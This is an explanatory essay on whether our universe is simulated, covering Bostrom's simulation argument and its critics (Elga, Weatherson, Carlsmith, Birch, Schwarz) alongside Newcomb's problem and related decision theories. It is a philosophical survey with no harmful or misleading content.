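# Is our universe simulated, and do our choices feed someone else's predictions?

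## What does it mean to ask whether one's universe is simulated?

The simulation hypothesis is the proposal that the world around us, perhaps including us, is a computer simulation running somewhere else. Descartes considered a similar idea when he imagined that a demon might be feeding him false experiences, but the modern version starts from the engineering prospect of computers powerful enough to run minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), with an argument based on how many simulated people there may one day be. A separate literature in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, asks what someone should do when another system has predicted their choice. The two subjects are connected because one way to predict a person is to simulate that person.

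A simulation here means a computation that another system carries out and whose states include observers, which are beings with experiences, or at least with beliefs and choices. Even a detailed weather model doesn't qualify, because it contains no observers. Simulators are the agents who run a simulation. The base level is the level of reality that no other level computes, and simulators may live there or in a simulation themselves. Bostrom compares this arrangement to virtual machines, the software computers that run inside physical ones. A virtual machine can simulate another virtual machine, and a simulated civilisation could likewise build computers and run its own simulations.

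Philosophers dispute whether a computation can contain experiences. Bostrom assumes that a mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons if the computer reproduced the brain's structure in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience depends on specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons. David Chalmers (2024) tries to answer his objections in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. The definition includes the words "or at least" because of this dispute. A forecaster who wants to know what a person will do needs only a computed stand-in that deliberates and decides the same way, whether or not it has experiences.

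Chalmers uses a broader definition in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+*. He counts people as being in a simulation if their senses take input from it and their actions feed back into it. That includes Neo in *The Matrix*, whose biological brain sits in a pod outside the computer. The narrower definition excludes Neo but still includes what Chalmers calls pure sims, whose brains are part of the computation.

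### Universes, partial worlds and copies

Simulators could compute a whole universe by choosing its laws and a starting state, then letting the program run. Any observers would arise through those laws, as people did on Earth, and the simulators might not know where to look for them. Bostrom judges that simulating our entire universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless radically new physics is discovered. But this judgment applies to computers that obey the physics we know, and he allows that the physics of the simulators' universe may not resemble ours.

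A partial simulation takes less computation than a full one. It simulates some minds in detail, whether a whole planet of them or only a few, and everything else roughly. Bostrom's main example, the ancestor-simulation, reproduces the mental history of humankind. Its program can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. He also considers "me-simulations", in which one person has a full mind and everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated in just enough detail that the one real inhabitant doesn't notice. It is unclear how small a simulated world can be. Chalmers points out that someone who comes home to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco must have got them from some model of San Francisco, so a simulation of New York alone would have to keep expanding to include other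 places.

An even smaller simulation would copy one decision maker for only as long as one decision takes. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of a duplicated decision maker in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in his battlestation on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force informs him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences all match his own, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless he acts to surrender within ten minutes. Elga's duplicate lives in a laboratory, but the story works as well with a computed one, if computations can have experiences. At Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for one brain, ten minutes would take fewer than 10²⁰ operations, compared with his estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ for the whole mental history of humankind.

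What inhabitants can trust depends on the kind of simulation they are in. Someone in a universe computed from its laws can discover those laws by doing physics. In a partial simulation, what astronomers observe may be faked. As Elga observes of Dr. Evil's duplicate, the copied decision maker has accurate memories of a real life that someone else lived.

### Being simulated and being read as a prediction

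Whether someone is simulated is a separate question from whether another system uses what they do as a prediction. The answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Whether a person is simulated and whether their choices feed someone else's predictions are separate questions. Suppose some simulators want to know what kinds of universe are possible, a motive Chalmers finds plausible, and run thousands of universes with different laws to see which ones form stars. A person who orders soup in one of those universes is simulated, but nobody uses the order to predict what anyone else will eat. In an unsimulated universe, a supermarket chain might test a new cereal in one town, count the boxes sold, and order stock for the whole country accordingly. A shopper who buys the cereal there contributes to a forecast about millions of strangers without being simulated. In practice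 the two may often go together, since Chalmers lists prediction, along with science and engineering, among the obvious reasons to run simulations.

A choice can feed into a prediction in more than one way. The most direct is for the predictor to run a copy of the chooser. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the chooser as a procedure, S, that takes in everything the chooser remembers and perceives and returns a decision. A predictor that runs a copy is then a program that calls S as a subroutine and uses the result directly in its calculation.

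A predictor can also reason about the chooser without simulating them. In Dai's terms, its program never calls S, but it calls another procedure whose output is logically linked to that of S. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, allow the predictor a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and they compare the chooser and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who types 6288 + 1048 into one and sees 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a looser link, in which the predictor looks at traits such as people's age and grades and uses statistical patterns in how similar people choose, without retracing anyone's reasoning.

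In the remaining route, the predictor may not know that the chooser exists. It predicts the next item in a stream of data by considering many programs that might be producing the stream, giving each a weight, and averaging their forecasts. The universal prior, which favours short programs, is one way to set the weights. Some of these programs may compute whole universes. If the chooser lives in one, and the predictor takes some part of that universe as the program's output, then the chooser's choices can change the average. The change cannot exceed the program's weight, so a choice inside a program with 2% of the total weight can change the forecast probability of the next item by at most two percentage points.

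### Self-locating uncertainty and the arithmetic of belief

A person can know everything about what the world contains and still not know which of its inhabitants they are. This is called self-locating uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Milder cases are common, such as Azhar, Guth and Namjoo's (2021) example of a person who feels certain of the time and then learns that their watch is broken.

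People who wonder whether they are simulated are usually uncertain both about what the world is like, including how many simulations it contains, and about which of its observers they are. Knowing exactly how many simulations there are may still not tell them which observer they are.

Either kind of belief comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0% to 100%. A prior is the credence someone holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. Odds are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out this rule in several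 equivalent forms.

A driver starts with a prior of 20% that she lives in a partial simulation that uses little computation. She drives toward the state line and finds the road closed, as the hero of *The Thirteenth Floor* does. In that film, as the Nautilus excerpt recounts, the simulators have built only Southern California. If the probability of finding the road closed is 30% in such a simulation and 3% otherwise, the Bayes factor is 10. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a credence of about 71%.

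Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such drivers, 200 are simulated, and 60 of those meet a closed road. Of the other 800, 24 do. She is one of the 84 who meet a closed road, and 60 of them are simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the general procedure, which sets the probability of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and then scales up the rest until they sum to one.

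The same factor works on any prior. A sceptic who starts at 1% ends at about 9%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at about 91%, so the two can agree on how strong the evidence from a closed road is and still disagree about whether they live in a simulation. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves every prior unchanged. Looking at a forest gives no evidence against a good enough simulation, because the forest would look exactly the same in it.

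Self-locating beliefs pose one problem for the procedure. Zeroing and rescaling can raise a credence to certainty but can never lower it again. Yet someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should become less certain as time passes. Philosophers have proposed several competing fixes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about making a choice that someone has tried to predict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied the chooser and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the chooser would take that box alone. The predictor has a good record, and the chooser knows all this. Neal spells out conditions that other writers often leave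 vague. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future, and the chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has permanently fixed the contents.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who follows causal decision theory rates each act by what it would cause. Nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the opaque box, so the probability p that it holds the million is the same for both acts. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the causal decision theorist takes both.

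Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the outcome and rates it by how good the news would be that one had done it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. If the chooser takes one box, the million is there with probability 99%, for an expected $990,000. If the chooser takes both, the expected sum is 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these payoffs, the calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is why Neal can construct the problem from statistical patterns and present-day technology.

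Updateless decision theory, as Dai's proposal came to be called, evaluates policies instead of single acts. A policy maps observations to actions, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs. The agent works out which policy would have been best to adopt before observing anything, then follows it. A policy of taking one box usually leads to a forecast of one box, which means the box is full. If forecasts are 99% accurate, this policy averages $990,000 and a policy of taking both boxes averages $11,000, so the updateless agent takes one box.

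Evidential and updateless agents therefore act alike here, but they act differently in another puzzle, counterfactual mugging. An honest and unerring predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents keep their money, because paying at that point gains them nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

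Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the case is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that once the boxes are in place the right act is to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares are unconvinced that the problem is unfair, because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, not to how the chooser arrives at it. Anyone can therefore get the million by predictably leaving the thousand.

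Evidential decision theory also has an awkward case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would not protect her. Some defenders reply that the agent can already feel the craving, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following a version of the theory with this defence built in smokes, and also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

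## Do the numbers of simulated people make it likely that we are simulated?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that powerful enough computers could run so many simulations of the past that simulated people who think they live in the early twenty-first century would far outnumber the people who really did. Anyone who expects that to happen, and cannot tell whether they are simulated, seems to have reason to believe they are.

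Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true. The first is that almost all civilisations at our stage fail to reach technological maturity, roughly the point at which they can build whatever physics permits. The second is that almost no mature civilisation spends much of its resources on ancestor-simulations. The third is that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, in which case we almost certainly are too. A person can accept his reasoning and still believe they are not simulated, as long as they expect civilisations to die out before maturity or to have little interest in running such simulations.

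### The premises and the formula

The first premise is Bostrom's assumption that a mind could run on silicon, which he calls substrate independence. It is popular among people who study the question. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March of that year how likely it is that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

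Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible. Respondents' reasons are more useful than the 90%. Several relied on the link between experience and how a brain functions. If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same job, the patient would still think and talk as before, and it would be strange if experience disappeared. Sceptics doubted that function is enough for experience. Respondents rated brain simulations as the computer systems most likely to support experience, which supports Bostrom's argument because his ancestor-simulations consist mostly of simulated brains.

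His other premise is that mature civilisations would have computing power to spare. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. His upper estimate for an ancestor-simulation is 10³⁶ operations, so one such computer could run at least a million of them in a second.

The formula then turns these premises into a fraction of observers. Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, and f_i the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations. Let N be the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. The average civilisation then contributes H unsimulated people and f_p × f_i × N × H simulated ones. The simulated fraction is

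f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N × H) / (f_p × f_i × N × H + H)

and H cancels, which leaves

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1).

Some invented values show how it behaves.

| Reach maturity (f_p) | Interested (f_i) | Simulations each (N) | Simulated people per unsimulated person | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
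| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

If N is in the millions, nearly everyone is simulated even under quite pessimistic guesses about survival and interest. Only a minuscule value of f_p or f_i would prevent this. Bostrom's first two propositions are that f_p is minuscule and that f_i is minuscule. If both are false, his third follows, which is that nearly everyone is simulated.

The argument leaves three options open, though readers have often taken it as a case for our being simulated. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restated the options in reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, who he said had misconstrued the argument. Bostrom's original paper suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them. In a 2008 FAQ he put the probability that we are simulated at something like 20%, and in more recent interviews he has declined to give a number. The three-way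 conclusion is also compatible with Harris's view, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, that the argument gives little support to the idea that we are simulated, because mature civilisations probably would not run many such simulations.

### The gap in the formula

The formula uses one average population, H, for every civilisation, but H should not have cancelled, because the civilisations that go on to run simulations may differ in size from those that never do. Bostrom found the mistake with the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki, and their 2011 paper, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, proposed two repairs.

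Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives a counterexample with only two civilisations. One has 10 people before it matures and then runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations of 10 people each. The other has a billion people and never simulates anyone. With f_p at one half, f_i at 1 and N at 1,000, the formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, or 99.8%. But only 10,000 of the slightly more than a billion people are simulated, or about one in 100,000.

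The corrected formula multiplies the number of simulated people per unsimulated person by the ratio of a typical simulating civilisation's early population to the average early population of all civilisations. In the table's second row, there were 1,000 simulated people per unsimulated person. If simulating civilisations have early populations a hundred times smaller than average, that number drops to 10 and f_sim is still 91%. If their early populations are 100,000 times smaller, it drops to 0.01 and f_sim is 1%.

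Bostrom and Kulczycki's first repair adds the assumption that such vast differences do not occur, because the length of the stage before maturity does not usually differ enormously between civilisations. A civilisation that stagnated at our level for a hundred million years would violate this assumption, and we have only one civilisation to observe. Their second repair uses our knowledge of our own place in history. A stagnant civilisation might contain an immense number of people, but most of them would have a far longer history behind them than we do, so they would not count as observers with experiences like ours.

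Wehr (2017) tried to write both repaired arguments in predicate logic and found errors in each. Wehr fixed them but judged the results much less impressive than they had first appeared, because vague words for how large or small a quantity was had made the originals seem stronger. Chalmers adds in his *Online Appendices for Reality+* that the formula omits unsimulated people with primitive-seeming lives, whom mature civilisations could also create, for instance on terraformed planets. The argument still works if N is as large as Bostrom thinks it could be, but it now depends more heavily on N being that large.

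### From a fraction to a credence

Suppose the fraction is 99.9%. It still takes another premise to get from there to a belief about oneself, and Bostrom supplies what he calls a bland indifference principle. Someone who knows that a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and who has no information that makes their own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones, should have credence x in being simulated:

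Cr(simulated | f_sim = x) = x.

Someone unsure of the fraction f_sim should average over its possible values. If they think there is a 20% chance that f_sim is 99.9% and an 80% chance that it is zero, they should be about 20% confident that they are simulated.

Elga gives the clearest support for indifference. He thinks Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, which is reason enough to surrender. Elga argues for the 50% with a simpler case. Researchers copy a sleeping man named Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate both wake, and neither can tell which one he is. The toss affects neither of them, so each should be 10% confident of heads. In a second version, the researchers let only one of them wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and keep the other in a coma. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has still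 learned nothing about the coin and should stay 10% confident of heads.

The second version can be treated as the first plus the information that either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate. Let a be my credence in being Al before I learn this. My credences in the two possibilities are then 0.1a and 0.9(1 − a). For my credence in heads to stay at 10% after I learn it, 0.1a must equal one ninth of 0.9(1 − a), which is 0.1(1 − a). So a equals 1 − a, and both are one half. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why waking up would be evidence about the coin.

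Elga's reasoning covers only people whose experiences match exactly. Bostrom concedes that an ancestor-simulation would not reproduce anyone's life in every detail, so his principle must also cover people who merely have the same general kind of experience. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson objects to this extension.

Weatherson's main counterexample uses an invented property. A woman knows that more than 90% of human-like observers are simulated, and that last night she stubbed her toe while sitting in a rocking chair with a beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about Bostrom. Almost certainly nobody else has had exactly that experience. Someone is a "suman" if they are either an unsimulated person who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and so are more than 85% of all observers.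 The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. If indifference applies to every property she is unsure of, her credence must exceed 90% that she is simulated and 85% that she is a suman, so it must be at least 75% that she is both. But a simulated suman has not had the toe-stubbing experience, so she would have to be at least 75% confident that she never had an experience she remembers.

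The obvious fix is to exclude "suman" as a contrived property about which she has relevant information. Weatherson replies that no purely formal rule can do this, because we can just as well define "human" in terms of "suman". He then considers a more modest indifference principle, which applies to what she should believe before she has any evidence. He finds this principle reasonable, but it leads to Bostrom's result only if all her later evidence is neutral about whether she is simulated. He gives two main reasons to doubt that the evidence is neutral.

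One objection is that evidence may include more than experience. On some theories, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. An unsimulated person's evidence might then include the fact that light is striking her eyes, which could not be true of someone with only simulated eyes. Bostrom replied in 2005 that if most people like us are simulated, illusions are so widespread that we should stop trusting our senses on the narrow question of what our bodies are physically made of. Chalmers makes the same point with the example of a zoo. Seeing a zebra is normally good evidence that one is there, but not for a visitor who knows that most zoos display holograms. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, because a theory of evidence that let people keep trusting their eyes in a zoo full of holograms would be a bad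 theory.

Weatherson's other reason is harder to answer. Bostrom's argument depends on a stubbed toe being equally likely in a simulated life and an unsimulated one. We may have no reason to think it is likelier in an unsimulated life, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is equally likely in both. Weatherson thinks a person can know that most human-like beings are simulated and still be very confident that she is not, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

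### Finding oneself on the map

Carlsmith accepts a version of the argument but thinks the usual presentation starts in the wrong place. He separates two ways of making the argument.

Carlsmith reads Bostrom's paper as a Type 1 argument, which starts from scientific findings. We treat the estimates of computing power as probably right and draw a map of the world that includes our descendants and their many simulations. We are then supposed to realise that we cannot tell where on the map we are. This reasoning does work in a case where ten people are in identical white rooms, each with a different number from 1 to 10 on one hand. A sign in every room says that nine of them are simulated and that the numbers were assigned at random. Someone who sees a 3 and trusts the sign should be 90% confident of being simulated, because each of the ten people was equally likely to get the 3.

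But the map that science gives us is much more detailed than the sign. Carlsmith imagines an office worker watching television beside a bookshelf. The scientific authorities of a stable world government, which has never misled anyone as far as the worker knows, announce that humanity will run exactly a billion ancestor-simulations. They add that much of history will be lost by then, and that nobody in the simulations will have the same books as the worker. If the worker believes the whole broadcast, they can look at the shelf and conclude that they are not one of those simulated people.

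This reasoning seems less like a trick if we change the announcement. Suppose the government says it will never simulate humans and will instead run a billion simulations of squid people with tentacles, who live in young squid civilisations and expect to run simulations of their own. A viewer with human hands is plainly none of those squids, and most people find it reasonable to believe this government. Yet the bookshelf is the same kind of evidence as the hands, because each is something the viewer can observe and none of the simulated people on the map can.

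So a Type 1 argument works only if the viewer trusts what the broadcast says about computing power but rejects what it says about books. Philosophers call this selective scepticism. It is hard to justify when both claims come from the same source, and in real life we have better evidence that the stars are real than we have for any estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do. A related objection is that simulated people have no evidence about the computers that run them. Carlsmith allows that defenders may have replies, but he prefers not to rely on them.

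### Which worlds deserve equal credence?

A Type 2 argument does not need estimates of computing power. It starts with the credences that someone should have over possible worlds before learning which one is theirs. Carlsmith considers worlds with one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones, all with equal populations. On every planet, the government announces that its listeners are unsimulated and will run a billion simulations. A viewer hears this broadcast and sees a particular shelf of books. Nothing about the books suggests that they are more likely to turn up on the unsimulated planet than on any given simulated one, so the worlds that place them on different planets deserve equal credence beforehand. The viewer's experience also fits all of these worlds equally well. The viewer can therefore give the version in which they live on the unsimulated planet no more than about a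 billionth of the credence they give to worlds of this kind.

This answers the point about the bookshelf. The viewer's map was accurate about which people see which books, but the viewer had drawn only one map. A billion others with the same structure place those books on a simulated shelf, and the viewer had no reason to leave them out. This reply also gives Weatherson the positive judgment he asked for, that the details of an ordinary life are equally likely whether or not that life is simulated. He could still deny that rationality requires anyone to make that judgment.

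The result limits how confident a person can reasonably be that they are unsimulated and that nearly everyone like them is simulated. If they are certain that there are 999,999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, they can give at most a one-in-a-million probability to being unsimulated. If they give that ratio only a 20% probability, they can give at most a one-in-five-million probability to both the ratio being correct and their being unsimulated.

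Carlsmith's best support for this is a series of cases that are hard to treat differently. A scientist has built a scanner that copies whoever stands in a white room, and is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the scientist's present experiences. Each of them will face a button that does nothing. The scientist would be rash to feel sure of not being one of them. Now suppose the scanner has a flaw, so that the random speckles of light in each copy's vision differ from the original's. The scientist could reason that none of the copies will see *these* speckles, and relax. Then the scientist finds a note on the machine in which a student reports fixing the flaw. It is hard to believe that this note should take the scientist from near-certainty of not being a copy to near-despair. But if speckles make no difference, it is unclear why books should,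 and the bookshelf case has the same structure as the squid case.

Carlsmith thinks one should not believe even the squid government, the last case in the series. The relevant worlds are those in which one species simulates a second and leads the second to expect to simulate a third. Humans are no more likely beforehand to be the first species than the second. He admits that this is counterintuitive and would like a principled place to stop between the books and the squids, but he hasn't found one.

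### What the better version leaves open

The limit rules out one combination of beliefs without saying what should replace it. Carlsmith imagines someone who starts out almost certain of being unsimulated, with a 20% credence that most people in apparently early civilisations are simulated. They could keep the 20% and accept that they are about 20% likely to be simulated, as Bostrom seems to. Or they could cut the 20% to nearly zero and go on as before. The second option looks like wishful thinking, much as if the scientist concluded that the button must be broken because it would be unpleasant if it worked. But the Type 2 argument does not forbid it. (Teruji Thomas has argued that we should instead be almost certain that we are simulated.)

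It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends. Suppose the government promises to put a small tag reading "you are a sim" in every simulated person's field of vision. Carlsmith doesn't know whether seeing no tag is good evidence of being unsimulated. Counting the tags in the world the government describes can't settle this, because whether that world exists is itself in question. One has to decide in advance how likely various deceptions are. Judgments of similarity are a poor guide to that, because there is no standard measure of similarity between worlds and the judgments depend on how one describes the options. An old puzzle about indifference illustrates the problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because a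 half-foot side gives a face of a quarter of a square foot.

When simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, it matters less whether both are equally likely to have a given kind of life. Suppose an unsimulated person is a million times more likely than a simulated one to have a very dull life, perhaps because simulators mostly want entertainment. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by a billion to one, the odds are still a thousand to one that someone with such a life is simulated. This makes the argument more robust, but it also means that the number of people in a far-fetched story, if large enough, can outweigh nearly any evidence against that story.

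### Would anyone simulate minds like ours?

Under Type 2 reasoning, the size of the simulated population matters a great deal, but it has to be estimated separately, and the estimate depends on what simulators would want. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that they would want to create a large population like ours. They might do it for science or recreation, but he thinks making people live through our world's miseries would be a rather sadistic pastime, and in either case the simulators would have to deceive an enormous number of minds for no obvious purpose. He thinks the argument loses much of its force each time a defender says "who knows why they'd do it?"

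The small share of a mature civilisation's computing power that ancestor-simulations would need is also weaker evidence that we are simulated than it seems, because such a civilisation could run an astronomical number of equally small projects and would carry out only a few of them. The computing power that keeps one simulated person believing they live in the twenty-first century could instead run a mind that knows where it is and does something useful or enjoys itself. If civilisations mostly prefer minds of that kind, people in our apparent position may be a tiny share of all the minds that ever run on computers.

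But a tiny share of simulated minds can still be a majority of the people in our position. Suppose that 10¹¹ people live before maturity and that their descendants run 10¹⁸ minds. If one in ten thousand of those minds falsely believes that it lives in an early civilisation, there are 10¹⁴ of them, and 99.9% of the people who seem to live at our stage are simulated. If the share is one in a hundred million, there are 10¹⁰ of them, and the figure falls to 9%. Most people would call both shares "almost none", and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because no one has observed such civilisations.

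## Does the argument undermine its own evidence?

Bostrom bases his estimates of what a mature civilisation could compute on the physics we observe. But if we are simulated, the computer that runs us is at another level of reality, and we may learn from our physics only what the simulators chose to put in the program. Anyone who concludes from these estimates that we are probably simulated seems to lose their reason for believing the estimates. We could still be simulated, but estimates of computing power are a bad reason to think so.

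*On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (Birch 2012) argues that three claims cannot all be true. The first is that science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computation. The second is that nothing in my evidence bears on whether I am simulated, so I can't even appeal to having two physically real hands. The third is that I know at least as much about my own body as about the limits of computation. Bostrom needs the first claim to show that there could be huge numbers of simulations. He needs the second to justify his indifference principle, because anyone with evidence about whether they are simulated should use it instead of counting observers. He must therefore reject the third, and Birch sees no good reason to do so.

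Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, replies that simulated people have hands too. This follows Chalmers, who holds that most ordinary beliefs would still be true in a sufficiently detailed simulation. On his view, trees exist if something affects our senses and other objects in the ways that trees do, and in such a simulation something would. If we found out that we were simulated, we would still have hands, and we would have learned what they are ultimately made of. If Chalmers is right, having hands is no evidence about whether we are simulated, and Birch's example loses its force. The difficulty about computers remains, because a simulated physicist's true beliefs would be about matter inside the simulation, while Bostrom's argument depends on the computers outside it.

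### What could a simulated person know about the base level?

A computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. Chalmers uses this point in his *Online Appendices for Reality+* to answer the physicist Max Tegmark, who objected that we know essentially nothing about the computing resources of the universe that simulates us. Chalmers argues that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours.

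Birch thinks this works only if our world really has that capacity, and that simulators could fake it with little computation. They would only need to give one observer the experience of reading the right textbooks and instruments. No one has built a planet-sized computer in our world, so the simulators need not have simulated one. According to Birch, a simulated person can confidently infer only that at least one civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

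Birch allows an exception for exact copies. Elga's Dr. Evil can doubt which of two people he is without doubting physics, because he and his duplicate have the same evidence, and it comes from real observations. If he learned that bananas look a different colour to the duplicate, he would have to stop trusting his beliefs about the colour of bananas, but he could keep the rest. Bostrom's argument would therefore not undermine its own evidence if simulators generally reproduced the physics of their own world. Birch sees no reason to suppose they do, but Greene argues that researchers who want to know how history could have gone differently need simulations that respect the laws of nature. This makes faithful physics more likely in research simulations, but Greene is guessing at the simulators' motives.

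Bostrom's reply in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) doesn't require knowing what the simulators' world is like. He argues that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is what it seems to be, and the original argument shows that at least one of his three propositions is true. If we are simulated, simulations are possible, and he takes the third proposition to be true.

The second half of this reply goes too far if the third proposition is the one in Bostrom's original paper, that nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. As Birch points out, the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate me. The reply therefore supports only a weaker claim with four options: Bostrom's three, and a fourth, that I am simulated even if most people like me are not. Birch argues that I can't use this weaker claim to work out how confident to be that I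 am simulated.

Birch uses an analogy with DNA. If I know only that 60% of people carry some harmless sequence, I should be 60% confident that I carry it. Now suppose I know that the 60% figure is correct if I am *not* a carrier, and that if I am one, the true figure could be anything. Birch doubts that I must still be at least 60% confident of being a carrier. But that minimum follows from the rule for the simpler case. In the cases where the figure is correct, I must give three units of credence to being a carrier for every two I give to not being one. In every other case I am a carrier, so my total credence in being one can't be below 60%.

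The same arithmetic supports Bostrom's result. A person who is 70% confident that civilisations die out or lose interest must still be about 30% confident of being simulated, even if simulated people know nothing about the base level. The reasoning assumes that unsimulated people have sound evidence about computers, which leaves out the possibilities that I am a brain in a vat or that our scientists are mistaken. It also assumes that having this evidence is not a sign of being unsimulated. In the DNA example, if carriers of the sequence usually heard no figure, hearing one would suggest that I was not a carrier.

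### Schwarz's case for starting out sceptical

Schwarz (2026), in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that our evidence makes it less likely that we are simulated. He thinks this is improbable even before we consider any evidence.

Schwarz argues for the low prior by comparing simulation to other sceptical scenarios. Everything we have observed is compatible with the whole world turning into plum jam tomorrow, or with my being Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a quiet morning with a laptop in a café. We give such possibilities negligible credence although we can't rule them out, so they must have had very low prior probabilities. If a simulated person's experiences are deceptive, simulation is like the Napoleon case. Schwarz isn't sure Chalmers is wrong that simulated tables and trees are real, but he thinks it makes little difference. A simulation with real trees still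 requires an unobserved outer layer of reality, which he takes no more seriously than a café full of undetectable angels. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, and says we shouldn't try to argue with a sceptic from premises the sceptic accepts.

Schwarz's second premise is that most programs that generate a simulated person's experiences would generate much poorer and more chaotic ones than ours. One might object that simulators would want coherent worlds. Schwarz answers that, before looking at evidence, we have no right to assume anything about simulators' aims, or even that simulators exist, since the computer might have formed by chance. This is a fair point about priors. But Bostrom's simulators are the descendants of people like us, and he bases his claims about them on evidence. We can learn little about the programs such people would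 write by counting all possible programs.

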